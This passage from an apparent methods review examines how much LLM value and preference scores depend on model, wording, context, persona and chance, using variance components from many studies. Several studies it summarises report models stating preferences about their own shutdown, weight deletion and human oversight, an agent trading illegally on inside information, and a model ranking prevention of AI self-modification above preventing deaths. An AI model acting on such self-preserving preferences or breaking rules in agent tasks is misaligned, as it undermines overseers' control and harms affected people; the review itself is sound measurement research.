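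The reported intervals are much narrower than the ones for safety. For originality, the model's share has a 95% interval from 40.3% to 41.6%. Haase and colleagues resampled the answers within each combination of model and prompt, so the interval shows how much the share would change if the same models answered the same prompts again, but not how much it would change with a new set of models. An interval that covered new models would run from about 26% to 67%, assuming 12 independent models and every other component known exactly. Gringras resampled models, which is one reason the interval in that study is much wider, so the two studies' intervals aren't directly comparable.

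### How the chosen conditions set the shares

Two political studies reached nearly opposite results about how much the model matters. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave three political questionnaires to 26 models. Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, gave 70 political statements to seven models, ten times under each of 12 ideological personas and ten times with no persona. The model explained over 90% of the variance in the first study and less than 3% in the second.

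Bućan and colleagues explain that their results differ from those of Sakhawat and colleagues because they varied the persona and kept the wording fixed, while Sakhawat and colleagues did the reverse. Bućan and colleagues also chose their 12 personas to cover the political range, with both moderate and extreme versions. They acknowledge that this choice made it partly inevitable that personas would account for a large share of the variance. With only moderate personas, that share would have been smaller, even with the same models.

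A share of 3% might suggest that the models can hardly be told apart, but that doesn't follow. The coefficient for a model's average over the 13 conditions needs only the mean squares for the model and for the interaction. Dividing each share by its degrees of freedom gives these up to a common factor, which cancels out:

coefficient = 1 − (share of interaction / 72) / (share of model / 6).

On the economic scale, the shares are 8.37% and 2.50%, and the coefficient is 0.72. On the social scale, the shares are 5.08% and 0.72%, and the coefficient is 0.41. The persona's own share, about 90%, is not in the formula. The models' average economic positions can therefore differ fairly dependably even though the persona moves every model much further than the models differ from one another. These figures assume that the 13 conditions are a random sample of personas. They were not, so the figures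 show how the shares relate to the coefficient but are not estimates for personas in general.

### Designs in which the model is a source of error

These calculations all treat variance between models as the quantity of interest, but it becomes error when models are used to measure something else. The bottle data can illustrate both uses. To find which prompt produces the most original ideas, a researcher would treat the prompt as the object of measurement, and the coefficient for one answer from one model would be 36.4 / (36.4 + 12.1 + 10.6) = 0.62. For the number of ideas, the coefficient is only 0.09, so a single answer is almost useless for finding the prompt that produces the most ideas.

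In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. They compared the ratings with how much the teachers' students had learned over the year, after adjusting for earlier achievement and other factors. They defined the error as the squared difference between a model's standardized rating and this measure. After crossing lessons, aspects, models and prompts, they estimated how much each contributed to the variation in the errors.

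The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation. Most of the rest came from lessons and aspects of teaching that the models misjudged in similar ways, so switching to a different model would fix little. Averaging over models didn't help, and unanimous votes made the match with student learning worse. Hardy and Kim suspect that the models share these errors because they learned from similar text. The 15% may also be low because measures of student learning are noisy. The noise in a lesson's measure is the same for every model, so it counts as shared error and makes the models' own contribution look smaller.

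*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) has an even more complete design. It crosses patients, the objects of measurement, with models, prompt templates, answer formats and two views of the data, and estimates all 31 variance components. The main finding is that the ratings depend more on the model doing the rating than on the patient being rated.

These studies can't show which model has which values, but their design is right for researchers who use models to rate the honesty of other people's statements or to grade answers in a value test, as in Messing's crossed study of judges. A large model component would be a serious problem in either use, although it would be welcome in a test that ranks models.

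### The same preferences under five instruments

The published G study closest to values is about what models prefer to happen to them. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, losing memory between conversations, and keeping human oversight. Hung used five instruments:

- a choice between two described states
- a series of offers in which collecting points carries a rising cost, described in numbers
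- the same series with the cost described in words
- a direct question about how much of one outcome is worth how much of another
- a request to predict the model's own next choice

The first uses the prompt from Mazeika and colleagues, whose utilities are one kind of value score described at the start. Each combination of model, instrument and outcome had five repetitions.

The object of measurement is a model's profile, meaning how it ranks the 15 outcomes. Only five models had complete enough answers for the analysis.

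| Component | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 17.9% |
| Instrument × outcome | 29.7% |
| Model × outcome | 2.7% |
| Model × instrument × outcome | 18.6% |
| Chance between runs | 31.1% |

The third row shows the part of a model's ranking that stays the same under every instrument, which is where a profile that belongs to the model would appear. The fourth row shows the part that changes with the instrument. Together the two rows cover all the variation between models' profiles, and the fourth row accounts for 87.6% of it.

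Because instruments differ in precision, some of the instrument-dependent part could arise even if they all measured the same thing. Hung checked this with 200 simulated studies in which all five instruments measured the same true profile for each model. The instrument-dependent part averaged 27.8% in these simulations and never exceeded 44.2%. In the real data, it stayed between 78% and 93% when any one instrument or model was left out.

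The generalizability coefficient was 0.348 for the whole study and 0.051 for one instrument and one run. Doubling the repetitions from five to ten would raise the whole-study coefficient to 0.378, while doubling the number of instruments would raise it to 0.516. With five repetitions, reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments that differ as much as these five do, which would be hard to achieve. The choice between states and the prediction of that choice gave almost identical rankings (a correlation of 0.99), and the two series of offers also agreed well (0.86). The two kinds of instrument did not agree with each other (correlations of 0.01 and −0.29). Adding many variants of one instrument would therefore produce agreement without showing that the result holds for other instruments.

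When Hung analyzed each outcome separately, the coefficient for human oversight was 0.894, much higher than the average, so the five models differed on it in much the same way under all the instruments. From the same variance components, the estimated coefficient for a single run of one instrument is only 0.36. The 0.894 is probably too high, because it is the highest of 15 estimates, each based on five models. For four outcomes, including deletion of the model's weights, the estimated variance component for models was zero. As with other zero estimates, this doesn't show that the models agree about those outcomes.

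Two features of the study limit what it implies for values. First, Hung standardized scores separately for each model and instrument to put the five kinds of score on one scale. This removes any general tendency of a model to score higher than others, so the study can't show whether one model accepts the outcomes more readily overall. Second, the three excluded models were not a random subset. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, refused 18.4% of the questions and answered zero to every scored question about exchange rates, which might itself reflect a preference.

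It is also debatable whether all of the disagreement is error. Choosing between two outcomes and giving up points to avoid one are different tasks, and people's answers to such tasks don't always agree. But someone who reports that a model "prefers" an outcome usually means that the preference would hold in both tasks. Chiu and colleagues found a mismatch between direct questions and dilemmas, which suggests that measurements of values have a similar problem.

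Using only one wrapper, the fixed text around each item, also limits the coefficient when researchers measure a model's internal activity instead of its answers. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studies probes, simple formulas that turn internal activity into a score. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the reported number, and the coefficient with one wrapper was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.541.

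### What a full study of value scores would need

No published study appears to cross models with situations, wordings, framings, languages, personas, runs and judges for a value score. Hung planned to vary the deployment context, the wording and the entity an outcome happens to, but tested only one level of each and used only one language.

Several other studies have some of the necessary parts. The cultural benchmark of Didenko and colleagues covers 20 models, though only 11 answered in a second language. They compared the rankings under different conditions with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated. W shows whether the order held in the conditions they tested, but it can't be used to predict how a longer test would perform.

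For each question, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) calculates the standard deviation across ten repeated runs, across 30 versions of the prompt, and across the models' average answers. Because it treats each question separately, the spread between models combines differences that hold across questions with differences specific to that question. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) crosses the model's persona with the user's identity and stated opinion, and finds that no interaction among them explains more than 4.2% of the variance. Differences between items account for 58% to 66%, but the analysis leaves them in the residual, so a reader can't calculate how many items a ranking of models would need.

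The following design would fill the gaps for one value, such as honesty. The numbers are illustrative.

| Facet | Levels | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 20, from at least eight developers | Object of measurement |
| Situation | 60 dilemmas, drawn from a larger published set | Random |
| Wording | 3 paraphrases of each dilemma | Random, nested in situations |
| Format | Rating, forced choice, free answer | Fixed |
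| Framing | Advising someone, acting directly | Fixed |
| Language | 3 | Fixed |
| Persona | None, plus 5 drawn from real uses | Random, with "none" also analyzed alone |
| Run | 2 | Random |
| Judge | 3, for free answers only | Random |

Wording is nested within dilemma because each paraphrase belongs to one dilemma. The second paraphrase of the charity dilemma is unrelated to the second paraphrase of any other dilemma. Format is fixed because three formats are far too few to represent all possible formats, especially given Hung's results. The study would report results for each format as well as their average.

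A complete crossing would have 324 conditions for each dilemma and 777,600 answers in all. It would also have hundreds of variance components, most of them impossible to interpret. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, had the same problem with a political questionnaire. Their prompts could vary in eight ways, which gave 134,400 combinations. They tested 300 per block (one model at one numerical precision with one political persona), sampled to cover the levels of every factor evenly, so each of the 14 languages appeared about 21 times in a block. They say that such a sample can't identify every interaction.

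The value study could use 18 conditions per dilemma instead of 324, chosen so that each persona appears three times and each format, language and paraphrase six times. Different dilemmas would get different sets of 18, but all models must get the same set for a given dilemma so that none has an easier test.

This comes to 20 × 60 × 18 × 2 = 43,200 answers, enough to estimate how models interact with situations and with each of the other facets. The more complicated interactions would be combined in one term, which two runs of each prompt would separate from chance. A third of the answers would be free text, and three judges would grade each of those, giving 43,200 grades.

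Ratings, choices and grades use different scales, so the researchers would have to standardize them. They should do this within each format but across all models together, which preserves the differences between models that Hung's analysis removed. Refusals should have their own category from the start so that the most cautious models don't drop out of the analysis. To compute the intervals, the researchers should resample whole models, or each developer's models as a group if related models turn out to be similar.

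The study would need fewer answers than either Gringras or Bućan and colleagues collected, so the number of model calls is not a serious obstacle. Writing the test would take more work, because sixty dilemmas in three wordings, three languages and two framings make 1,080 texts, and someone has to check that each translation and paraphrase still describes the same dilemma.

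## Experiments that change wording, framing and task

Most researchers who study how conditions affect value scores change one condition at a time. They usually report how often an answer changed, how many differences were statistically significant, or how far apart the highest and lowest scores were. None of these figures is a variance component, although readers can sometimes calculate one from them.

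### Separating meaning from wording

Revising a prompt can change the question, its phrasing, or both. *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025) divides the variance in one model's answers into parts due to the prompt's meaning, its wording, and chance differences between runs.

Suppose the charity claimed 400 families in its newsletter, but its records show either 310 or 395. A model is probably less likely to mention the smaller error. These invented honesty scores are averages over many runs.

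| | Wording A | Wording B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records show 310 | 72 | 68 | 70 |
| Records show 395 | 54 | 46 | 50 |

Each row mean is 10 points from the overall average of 60, so the variance due to meaning is 100. The two wordings are each 2 points from their mean in the first row and 4 points in the second, so the variance due to wording is (4 + 16) / 2 = 10. If runs of the same prompt have a variance of 25, the total is 135. Meaning accounts for 74% of the total, wording for 7% and chance for 19%.

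Kunievsky and Evans applied this method to practical estimates, such as how many trucks someone needs to move a given number of boxes. Each task had three meanings (such as different numbers of boxes), 50 wordings of each meaning and 50 answers to each wording, or 7,500 answers per task. They had a model produce the wordings by translating each prompt through two other languages and back into English, then check that the request was still the same. Chance differences between answers to the same prompt made up the largest part of the variance for all five models. Larger models generally responded more to changes in meaning and slightly more to changes in wording.

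The method would work for values too, but the shares depend on which meanings the researchers choose, as with the personas in the study by Bućan and colleagues. If the second row had averaged 60 instead of 50, with the same gap between wordings, wording's share would rise from 7% to 17%, even though the model would be no more sensitive to wording.

Some answers have no natural order, such as a verdict on who is to blame in an argument. For these, Kunievsky and Evans replace variance with entropy, which measures how unpredictable an answer is. Repeated runs are even more necessary with entropy than with variance. If each wording has only one answer, knowing the wording is enough to predict the answer perfectly, so chance variation looks like an effect of wording.

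### Coherent preferences within one context

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that large models have coherent values. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent.

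They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their statistical model, an outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ{[μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]},

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean utility of 1, y has 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time.

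Larger models were more decisive, and utilities described their choices better. They also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices produce a cycle in two of the eight possible patterns, or 25% of the time. The rate for the largest models was below 1%, which is strong evidence that their choices follow some ordering. *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, a later study by Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), reports that this coherence also persisted when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into seven languages, rephrased them, relabeled the options or put unrelated text in front.

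However, a model can have no cycles in any context and still rank outcomes differently in each. For example, it might rank honesty above loyalty and loyalty above privacy when it writes a news article, but reverse that order when it writes a video script.

### The same choices in five tasks

Trhlik and colleagues tested how much five models' preferences change between contexts, using more than 1.2 million pairwise choices. The model either got the question alone or had to answer it while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. One line before the question named the task, and another after it told the model to reason within that task. The prompts did not assign the model an identity.

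Their first experiment compared 15 countries on six qualities, such as which country has better "vibes" or a higher life expectancy. They tested whether choices differed between each pair of contexts, with 60 tests per model. For Llama 3.3 70B, 22 of the 60 tests (37%) showed significant differences. Paraphrasing produced significant differences in 3 of 30 tests (10%), and changing the temperature did so in 8 of 150 (5%). The share of significant context tests was also 37% across all five models.

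These percentages are the share of tests that were significant, not the share of choices that changed. At the usual threshold, 5% of tests come out significant even if nothing has changed, so chance alone would produce the result for temperature. Chance could also explain the result for paraphrasing, since three or more of 30 independent tests would be significant by chance about 19% of the time. Chance can't plausibly explain the result for context, but we can't conclude that context has 3.7 times as large an effect as paraphrasing.

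The second experiment repeated part of Mazeika and colleagues' work with 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented, money, and an AI avoiding shutdown. The rank correlation between contexts averaged 0.96. Because ranks have the same spread in every context, about 96% of the variance in a model's ranks was stable across contexts. The 0.96 is also the generalizability coefficient for a single context when outcomes are the objects of measurement.

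The coefficient is high partly because the outcomes differ widely, ranging from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease. With 50 outcomes, even a correlation of 0.96 corresponds to a root-mean-square shift of about four places, and the average absolute shift was 2.5 places. Among the outcomes about human life, the correlation averaged 0.88.

Overall, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, although only 22% of the individual comparisons were significant. The first figure is higher because five contexts give ten comparisons for each outcome, and an outcome counts if any one of them is significant. A sixth context would add five comparisons per outcome, which could raise the 61% but not lower it.

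Exchange rates were less stable than the overall order. An exchange rate is the ratio of two utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues used to estimate, for example, how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Some reversals could matter for safety. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death for six of the seven world regions where the death might occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

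The claim of coherent utilities therefore holds in part. These results are consistent with the finding that choices within one context follow a consistent order, and the broad order holds across the tasks tested. The exchange rates and the order of similar outcomes vary too much to count as fixed properties of a model. The broad order also does little to distinguish one model from another, because most models rank saving a life above receiving money and receiving money above owing it.

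Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context in the country experiment, with 33 significant tests out of 60, and the small Llama 3.1 8B was the least, with 15. With the bare question, Claude gave the same answer in both option orders 92% of the time, compared with 79% for Llama. Trhlik and colleagues dropped the inconsistent answers, so they had more usable data for Claude and could detect smaller shifts. It is therefore too early to conclude that more capable models have less stable preferences.

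### Why counts and ranges are not variance components

The number of significant differences depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Suppose a change of framing raises a model's rate of honest answers from 70% to 75%. With 100 runs in each framing, the difference is 0.8 standard errors and not significant. With 1,000 runs in each, it is 2.5 standard errors and significant, although the framing component is the same in both studies.

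A range depends on how many conditions the researchers tried, because each new condition can widen it but never narrow it. If the logarithms of the exchange rates vary normally between contexts, their expected range over five contexts is 2.33 standard deviations. The observed range was a factor of 2.47, whose logarithm is 0.90, which implies a standard deviation of 0.39. Trhlik and colleagues also report that any two contexts typically differed by a factor of 1.55. The expected difference between two contexts is 1.13 standard deviations, which again gives a standard deviation of 0.39.

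| Contexts compared | Expected ratio of largest to smallest rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 4.3 |

All four rows describe the same amount of variation. A context one standard deviation from the average changes the exchange rate by a factor of about 1.5, and the variance between contexts is 0.39² = 0.15 on the log scale.

This variance probably overestimates the context component, because it includes error in the fitted utilities. Ratios also exaggerate small changes near zero. Trhlik and colleagues measure utility from a baseline of "no change", so if an outcome's utility rises from 0.1 to 0.3, its exchange rate with every other outcome triples, even though its utility has hardly changed. It would therefore be better to calculate the components from the utilities themselves.

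### Moral verdicts on rewritten stories

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models judged whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict. Another model rewrote each story in 11 ways, which led to 129,156 judgments. The table shows how often a verdict differed from the model's usual one for the original story. The last two columns come from a smaller test with 100 original stories, in which only the instructions changed.

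| Model | Surface edit | Point of view | Persuasion | Explanation first | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 30% | 21% |
| All | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

Surface edits included removing a sentence or changing a trivial detail, and they changed 7.5% of verdicts. The models also judged every original story three times, and the three verdicts were not all the same in 8.3% of cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore conclude that the effect of surface edits is largely within the range of chance.

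But the 8.3% is the rate at which three answers fail to agree, while the 7.5% is the rate at which one new answer differs from the majority of three. If a model gives an unusual verdict in one run out of 20, three runs will disagree about 14% of the time, but a new run will differ from the majority only about 6% of the time. With two possible verdicts, the second rate is always between a third and two thirds of the first. Chance alone should therefore change about 3% to 5.5% of verdicts here, which is less than 7.5%, so the surface edits probably do have a small effect. The effect is clearest for GPT-4.1, where 7.3% of verdicts changed and chance would change at most 2.6%. For DeepSeek, chance could explain the whole 8.2%.

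The changes in point of view had a much larger effect, though point of view may not be the main cause. The original posts were already in the first person, yet first-person rewrites still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for third-person rewrites. The first-person versions dropped the forum's language and ended with the question "Am I at fault?" A model's verdict may change when the story no longer looks like a post from a forum with its own customs.

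The persuasion edits also changed the meaning, for instance by adding that everyone the narrator had asked took the narrator's side. A reasonable judge might consider such information, so the 10.8% is not purely an effect of presentation.

Changing the instructions affected verdicts about as much as changing the point of view. One version required the model to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict, and another moved the same instructions to the system prompt, which sets general rules for a conversation. When the models received only the story and gave open-ended advice, 55% of verdicts changed. Some of those changes come from grading, because another model had to sort the advice into the five verdicts. Two people who sorted 100 responses, including extra ambiguous ones, agreed on only 66%. Still, the share of responses that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, which seems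 too large a drop for grading errors to explain.

The choice of stories also affects these rates. Across the rewrites, 54.0% of the original "no one at fault" verdicts changed, compared with 8.9% of the original "other party at fault" verdicts. A test of hard dilemmas will therefore tend to have larger wording and framing components than a test of clear cases.

### Rewording an agent's instructions

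Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, come closest to reporting a variance component for wording. They tested nine models as agents that must take or decline a particular action. In one scenario, the agent can stop a chemical leak but has orders to wait for a legal review. In the others, it can recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer, or disclose details of a company's data policy.

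Each scenario had five complete rewordings and five levels of seriousness, with 100 runs for each combination. The design therefore crosses wording with meaning. At each level, Libert and colleagues calculated how often the agent took the action under each wording, and then

variance between wordings = variance of the five rates − p × (1 − p) / 100,

where p is the average rate. As in a G study, the subtraction removes the variation that chance would produce anyway. They averaged the result over the five levels and converted it into a stability score,

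S = 1 − √(variance between wordings / 0.30),

where 0.30 is the largest variance that five rates can have. To recover the variance, we can reverse the formula and calculate 0.30 × (1 − S)². Llama 3.3 had a stability of 0.59 in the data-policy scenario, which gives a variance of 0.050 and a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. A researcher who wanted to reduce this source of error to 5 points would have to average over about 20 wordings.

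Rewording changed the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action by up to 99 percentage points, from almost never to almost always, at the same level of seriousness. The standard deviation across the five wordings could be anywhere from 35 to 54 points, depending on the other three rates. This 99-point range is the largest of 135 (nine models, three scenarios and five levels), so it isn't typical. But large effects were common, and eight of the nine models had a range above 50 points in at least one scenario.

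Libert and colleagues also reworded an older scenario in which an agent can trade illegally on inside information. They changed surface details such as the company's name, the names of the agent's tools, the formatting and the sentence structure. The rate of illegal trading varied by 70.7 points for DeepSeek V3.1, 71.3 for Mistral Small 3.2 and 88.7 for Llama 3.3. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B did not trade illegally in any version. They may have a firm disposition against insider trading, or they may have learned to recognize this published scenario. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

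A smaller design can easily miss effects of this size. One five-day project in 2026 tried 26 prompt variations on 14 models, in tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy. It used only two or three base prompts per test, and ran each base prompt 20 times and each variation four times. For a yes-or-no score, the standard error of a difference could be as high as 27 points for one prompt and 19 points for the average of two. Most results were inconsistent across models and tests, although presenting the request as hypothetical consistently raised sycophancy. With so few runs, the inconsistency could reflect real differences in how models react, or only chance. It would have been better to use the same budget on more base prompts and fewer kinds of variation.

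### Effects that models share and effects that reorder them

Suppose two models are each honest in 60 of 100 dilemmas, and a new framing changes 24 of each model's answers. If all the changes are from honest to dishonest, both models drop to 36 and remain tied. If the first model loses 24 honest answers and the second gains 24, their scores become 36 and 84. Each model changes 24% of its answers in both cases, but only the second case adds to relative error.

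With two framings, a researcher can separate these effects by calculating each model's change in score. The average change is the shared framing effect. The changes vary between models because of chance and the interaction between model and framing. To estimate the interaction component, the researcher subtracts the variance due to chance from the variance of the changes, then halves the result, because each change is the difference between two scores with their own interaction effects.

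In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule could help someone. They then made the benefits explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with a relative. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. They averaged the results over three ways of asking the question and both orders of the options, so the wording of the question is unlikely to explain the shift.

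They also plotted each model's rate of rule-breaking in the changed dilemmas against its rate in the originals. The slopes were close to 1, so strict models shifted about as much as lenient ones. Models could still change order with a slope of 1 if they were scattered widely around the line. If the shifts were spread evenly between 5 and 15 points, their variance would be 8.3 and the interaction component about 4.2, a standard deviation of only 2 points. The models' median rates in the original dilemmas ranged from below 25% to about 50% or more, so interactions of that size would reorder only models that were already close.

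These edits changed the meaning of the dilemmas, and people responded to them too. In a survey of 132 people, replacing a stranger with a relative had the largest effect, 12.2 points. Most models responded more strongly to explicit benefits, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the exceptions. A test that used only one of these edits could therefore change which models appear most sensitive.

In the country experiment, context also shifted every model in the same direction. Compared with its own average across contexts, each model ranked Global South countries higher when writing a video script and Global North countries higher when given the bare question. On subjective qualities, the gap between the two groups moved by 1.9 rank positions on average. A researcher who used only the bare question would get a result near the end of each model's range that most favors the North. Comparisons between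 models might still be sound, but claims about how strongly any one model favors the North would not be.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence on value scores in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*. They compared ten models' answers to a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire with their answers to concrete conflicts, such as whether a country should build a dam that would increase its power but damage ecosystems downstream. They calculated how the priority of each of ten values, relative to the model's other values, changed between the two tests.

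On average, 7.8 of the ten models moved in the same direction on a given value. If each model moved at random, the majority would average 6.2 models, not 5, because the larger group always counts as the majority. The models agreed more than chance would predict, but far from completely. Benevolence and tradition rose in all ten models, while conformity fell in nine. Security rose in five and fell in five, so the questionnaire may be a poor guide to which models will put security first in a real conflict.

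Agreement was slightly higher, at 8.1 models, when Zhang and colleagues added time pressure and high stakes to the conflicts. Security then rose in all ten models. But eight of the ten models come in pairs from the same developer, so the set provides less evidence than ten unrelated models would. Counting only the direction of each change also ignores its size. A value that rose by 0.1 in one model and by 2 in another would count as agreement, even though the gap between the models had changed considerably.

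Rewording can change the gaps between models. In the insider-trading scenario, neither Llama 3.3 nor GPT-5 broke the law under some company names, but their rates of lawbreaking were 88.7 points apart in another version. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude's. This suggests a similar interaction, but to confirm it we would also need to know the direction of the changes.

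### Data that would give the components

Estimating the variance components requires a crossed design with at least two runs of each combination. Several of these studies collected suitable data but published other summaries of it instead.

| Study | Main summary | What would give the components |
|---|---|---|
| Trhlik and colleagues | Significant tests, rank correlations and ratios | Utilities for each model, outcome and context, with their standard errors |
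| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Share of verdicts that changed | Each verdict coded as blaming the narrator or not, and a second run of every rewrite |
| Sauter and Schirmer | Average shift for each model | Rates for each model, dilemma and edit |
| Libert and colleagues | Stability of each model in each scenario | Rates for each model under each wording |
| Zhang and colleagues | Number of models that moved the same way | The size of every shift and its standard error |

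Trhlik and colleagues have released their individual choices, so others could run this analysis without new model calls. For each outcome, they could estimate how much of the variation comes from the model, the context and the interaction between them. They should fix the scale of the utilities the same way for every model and context, because otherwise a model that is merely more decisive will seem to have stronger values. With only five models, the intervals would be about as wide as those in Gringras's safety study.

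## Experiments that change persona and language

Studies of persona and language usually report correlations or the spread of one model's answers. Both can make scores look stable even when the ranking of the models changes, so it helps to convert them into variance components.

### Two kinds of stability across conversations

In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) gave a 40-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire to 21 models after short conversations about grammar, jokes, poems, history or chess, with a second copy of the model playing the user. In some experiments, the tested model played one of 60 characters from Tolkien's books or one of 50 real people. A model that imitates Gandalf well should express the same values after talking about chess as after talking about grammar.

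To measure rank-order stability, they ranked the personas by their scores on one value after each topic and correlated the rankings. To measure profile stability, which psychologists call ipsative stability, they ranked one persona's ten values after each topic and correlated those rankings. They then averaged the correlations over all pairs of topics.

When the topic changed, the most stable model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, had a rank-order stability of 0.43 for personas based on fictional characters and 0.50 for personas based on real people. Two studies of human participants found higher stability over time, with 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28. Without a persona, Mixtral's profile stability was 0.84. All of these models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

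When Mixtral's conversations grew from 3 to 43 messages, rank-order stability fell from 0.42 to about 0.16, but profile stability hardly changed. The variance components explain how this can happen. If all scores have a similar spread, then approximately

rank-order stability = [σ²(persona) + σ²(persona × value)] / [σ²(persona) + σ²(persona × value) + σ²(persona × topic) + σ²(residual)]

profile stability = [σ²(value) + σ²(persona × value)] / [σ²(value) + σ²(persona × value) + σ²(value × topic) + σ²(residual)].

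The value component is large if every persona puts benevolence well above power. It raises profile stability but does not affect rank-order stability. In this invented example, both interactions with topic are zero.

| | Short conversation | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Persona | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Persona × value | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Residual | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Rank-order stability | 0.50 | 0.17 |
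| Profile stability | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The personas have become almost identical, yet each one's profile is as stable as before. Kovač and colleagues checked for this convergence and found that the personas did drift toward a similar profile.

Rank-order stability is also the generalizability coefficient for one conversation, with personas as the objects of measurement. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reaching a coefficient of 0.80 would require averaging over six short conversations or 21 long ones. The published correlations compare only conversations on different topics, so some of the instability may come from chance rather than topic. Each topic had five random seeds, so comparing conversations on the same topic would show how much comes from chance.

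### Variation within and between personas

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, separated chance from persona by repeating every question. They had 15 models answer the 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as each of 100 personas, ten times each, on a scale from 0 to 5. Let μ(p, q) and σ(p, q) be the mean and standard deviation of the ten ratings that a model gives as persona p on question q. Then

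robustness R = 1 / [average of σ(p, q) over all personas and questions]

susceptibility S = average over questions of the standard deviation of μ(p, q) between personas.

Robustness varied by a factor of 33, from 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 to 107.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while susceptibility varied by a factor of only 1.6, from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

If we treat all 15 models as one crossed study, the two measures cover these components:

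| Component | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Persona, and persona × question | S |
| Model × persona, and model × persona × question | S |
| Chance between runs | 1/R, and to a small extent S |
| Model, and model × question | Neither |

Squaring 1/R underestimates the chance component, because 1/R is an average standard deviation and the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1/R is 0.0093 and its square is 0.00009. Ten whole-number ratings that are not all equal have a standard deviation of at least 0.316, reached when nine are equal and the tenth differs by one point. At least 97% of Claude's combinations of persona and question must therefore have had no variation, and the average variance must be at least 0.316 × 0.0093 = 0.003. The same calculation gives at least 0.097 for DeepSeek V3.

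Squaring S gives about 0.56 for Claude and 0.49 for DeepSeek, so persona seems to add far more variance than chance in both models. These figures are for a temperature of 0.1, and robustness depends heavily on temperature. Robustness would be infinite for a model that always gave the same rating.

The model-by-persona interaction matters most for ranking models, but susceptibility (S) combines it with effects that all models share. Two models have the same S if a change of persona moves their scores by the same amount, in the same or opposite directions.

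Some shared effects are clearly large. Averaged over the models, one persona scored 4.58 on respect for authority and another scored 1.64. Costa and colleagues picked these two personas as examples of large shifts, but the gap between them is still almost twice the range of the models' scores without a persona (1.60 to 3.20). The individual ratings are public, so others could estimate how much of S comes from the models' separate reactions.

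Differences between model families accounted for most of the variation in robustness, with an eta-squared of 0.96 on the log scale. For susceptibility, eta-squared was 0.54, which was not significant. Costa and colleagues conclude that later training mainly determines robustness, while the initial training on text mainly determines susceptibility. The first conclusion is plausible, though models in a family share more than their training methods. The second is weaker, because sorting 15 models into six families at random would give an eta-squared of about 0.36, so 0.54 is compatible with either a moderate family effect or none. Later training can also change susceptibility. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that susceptibility rose sharply and robustness fell in models whose narrow fine-tuning had made them misbehave more broadly.

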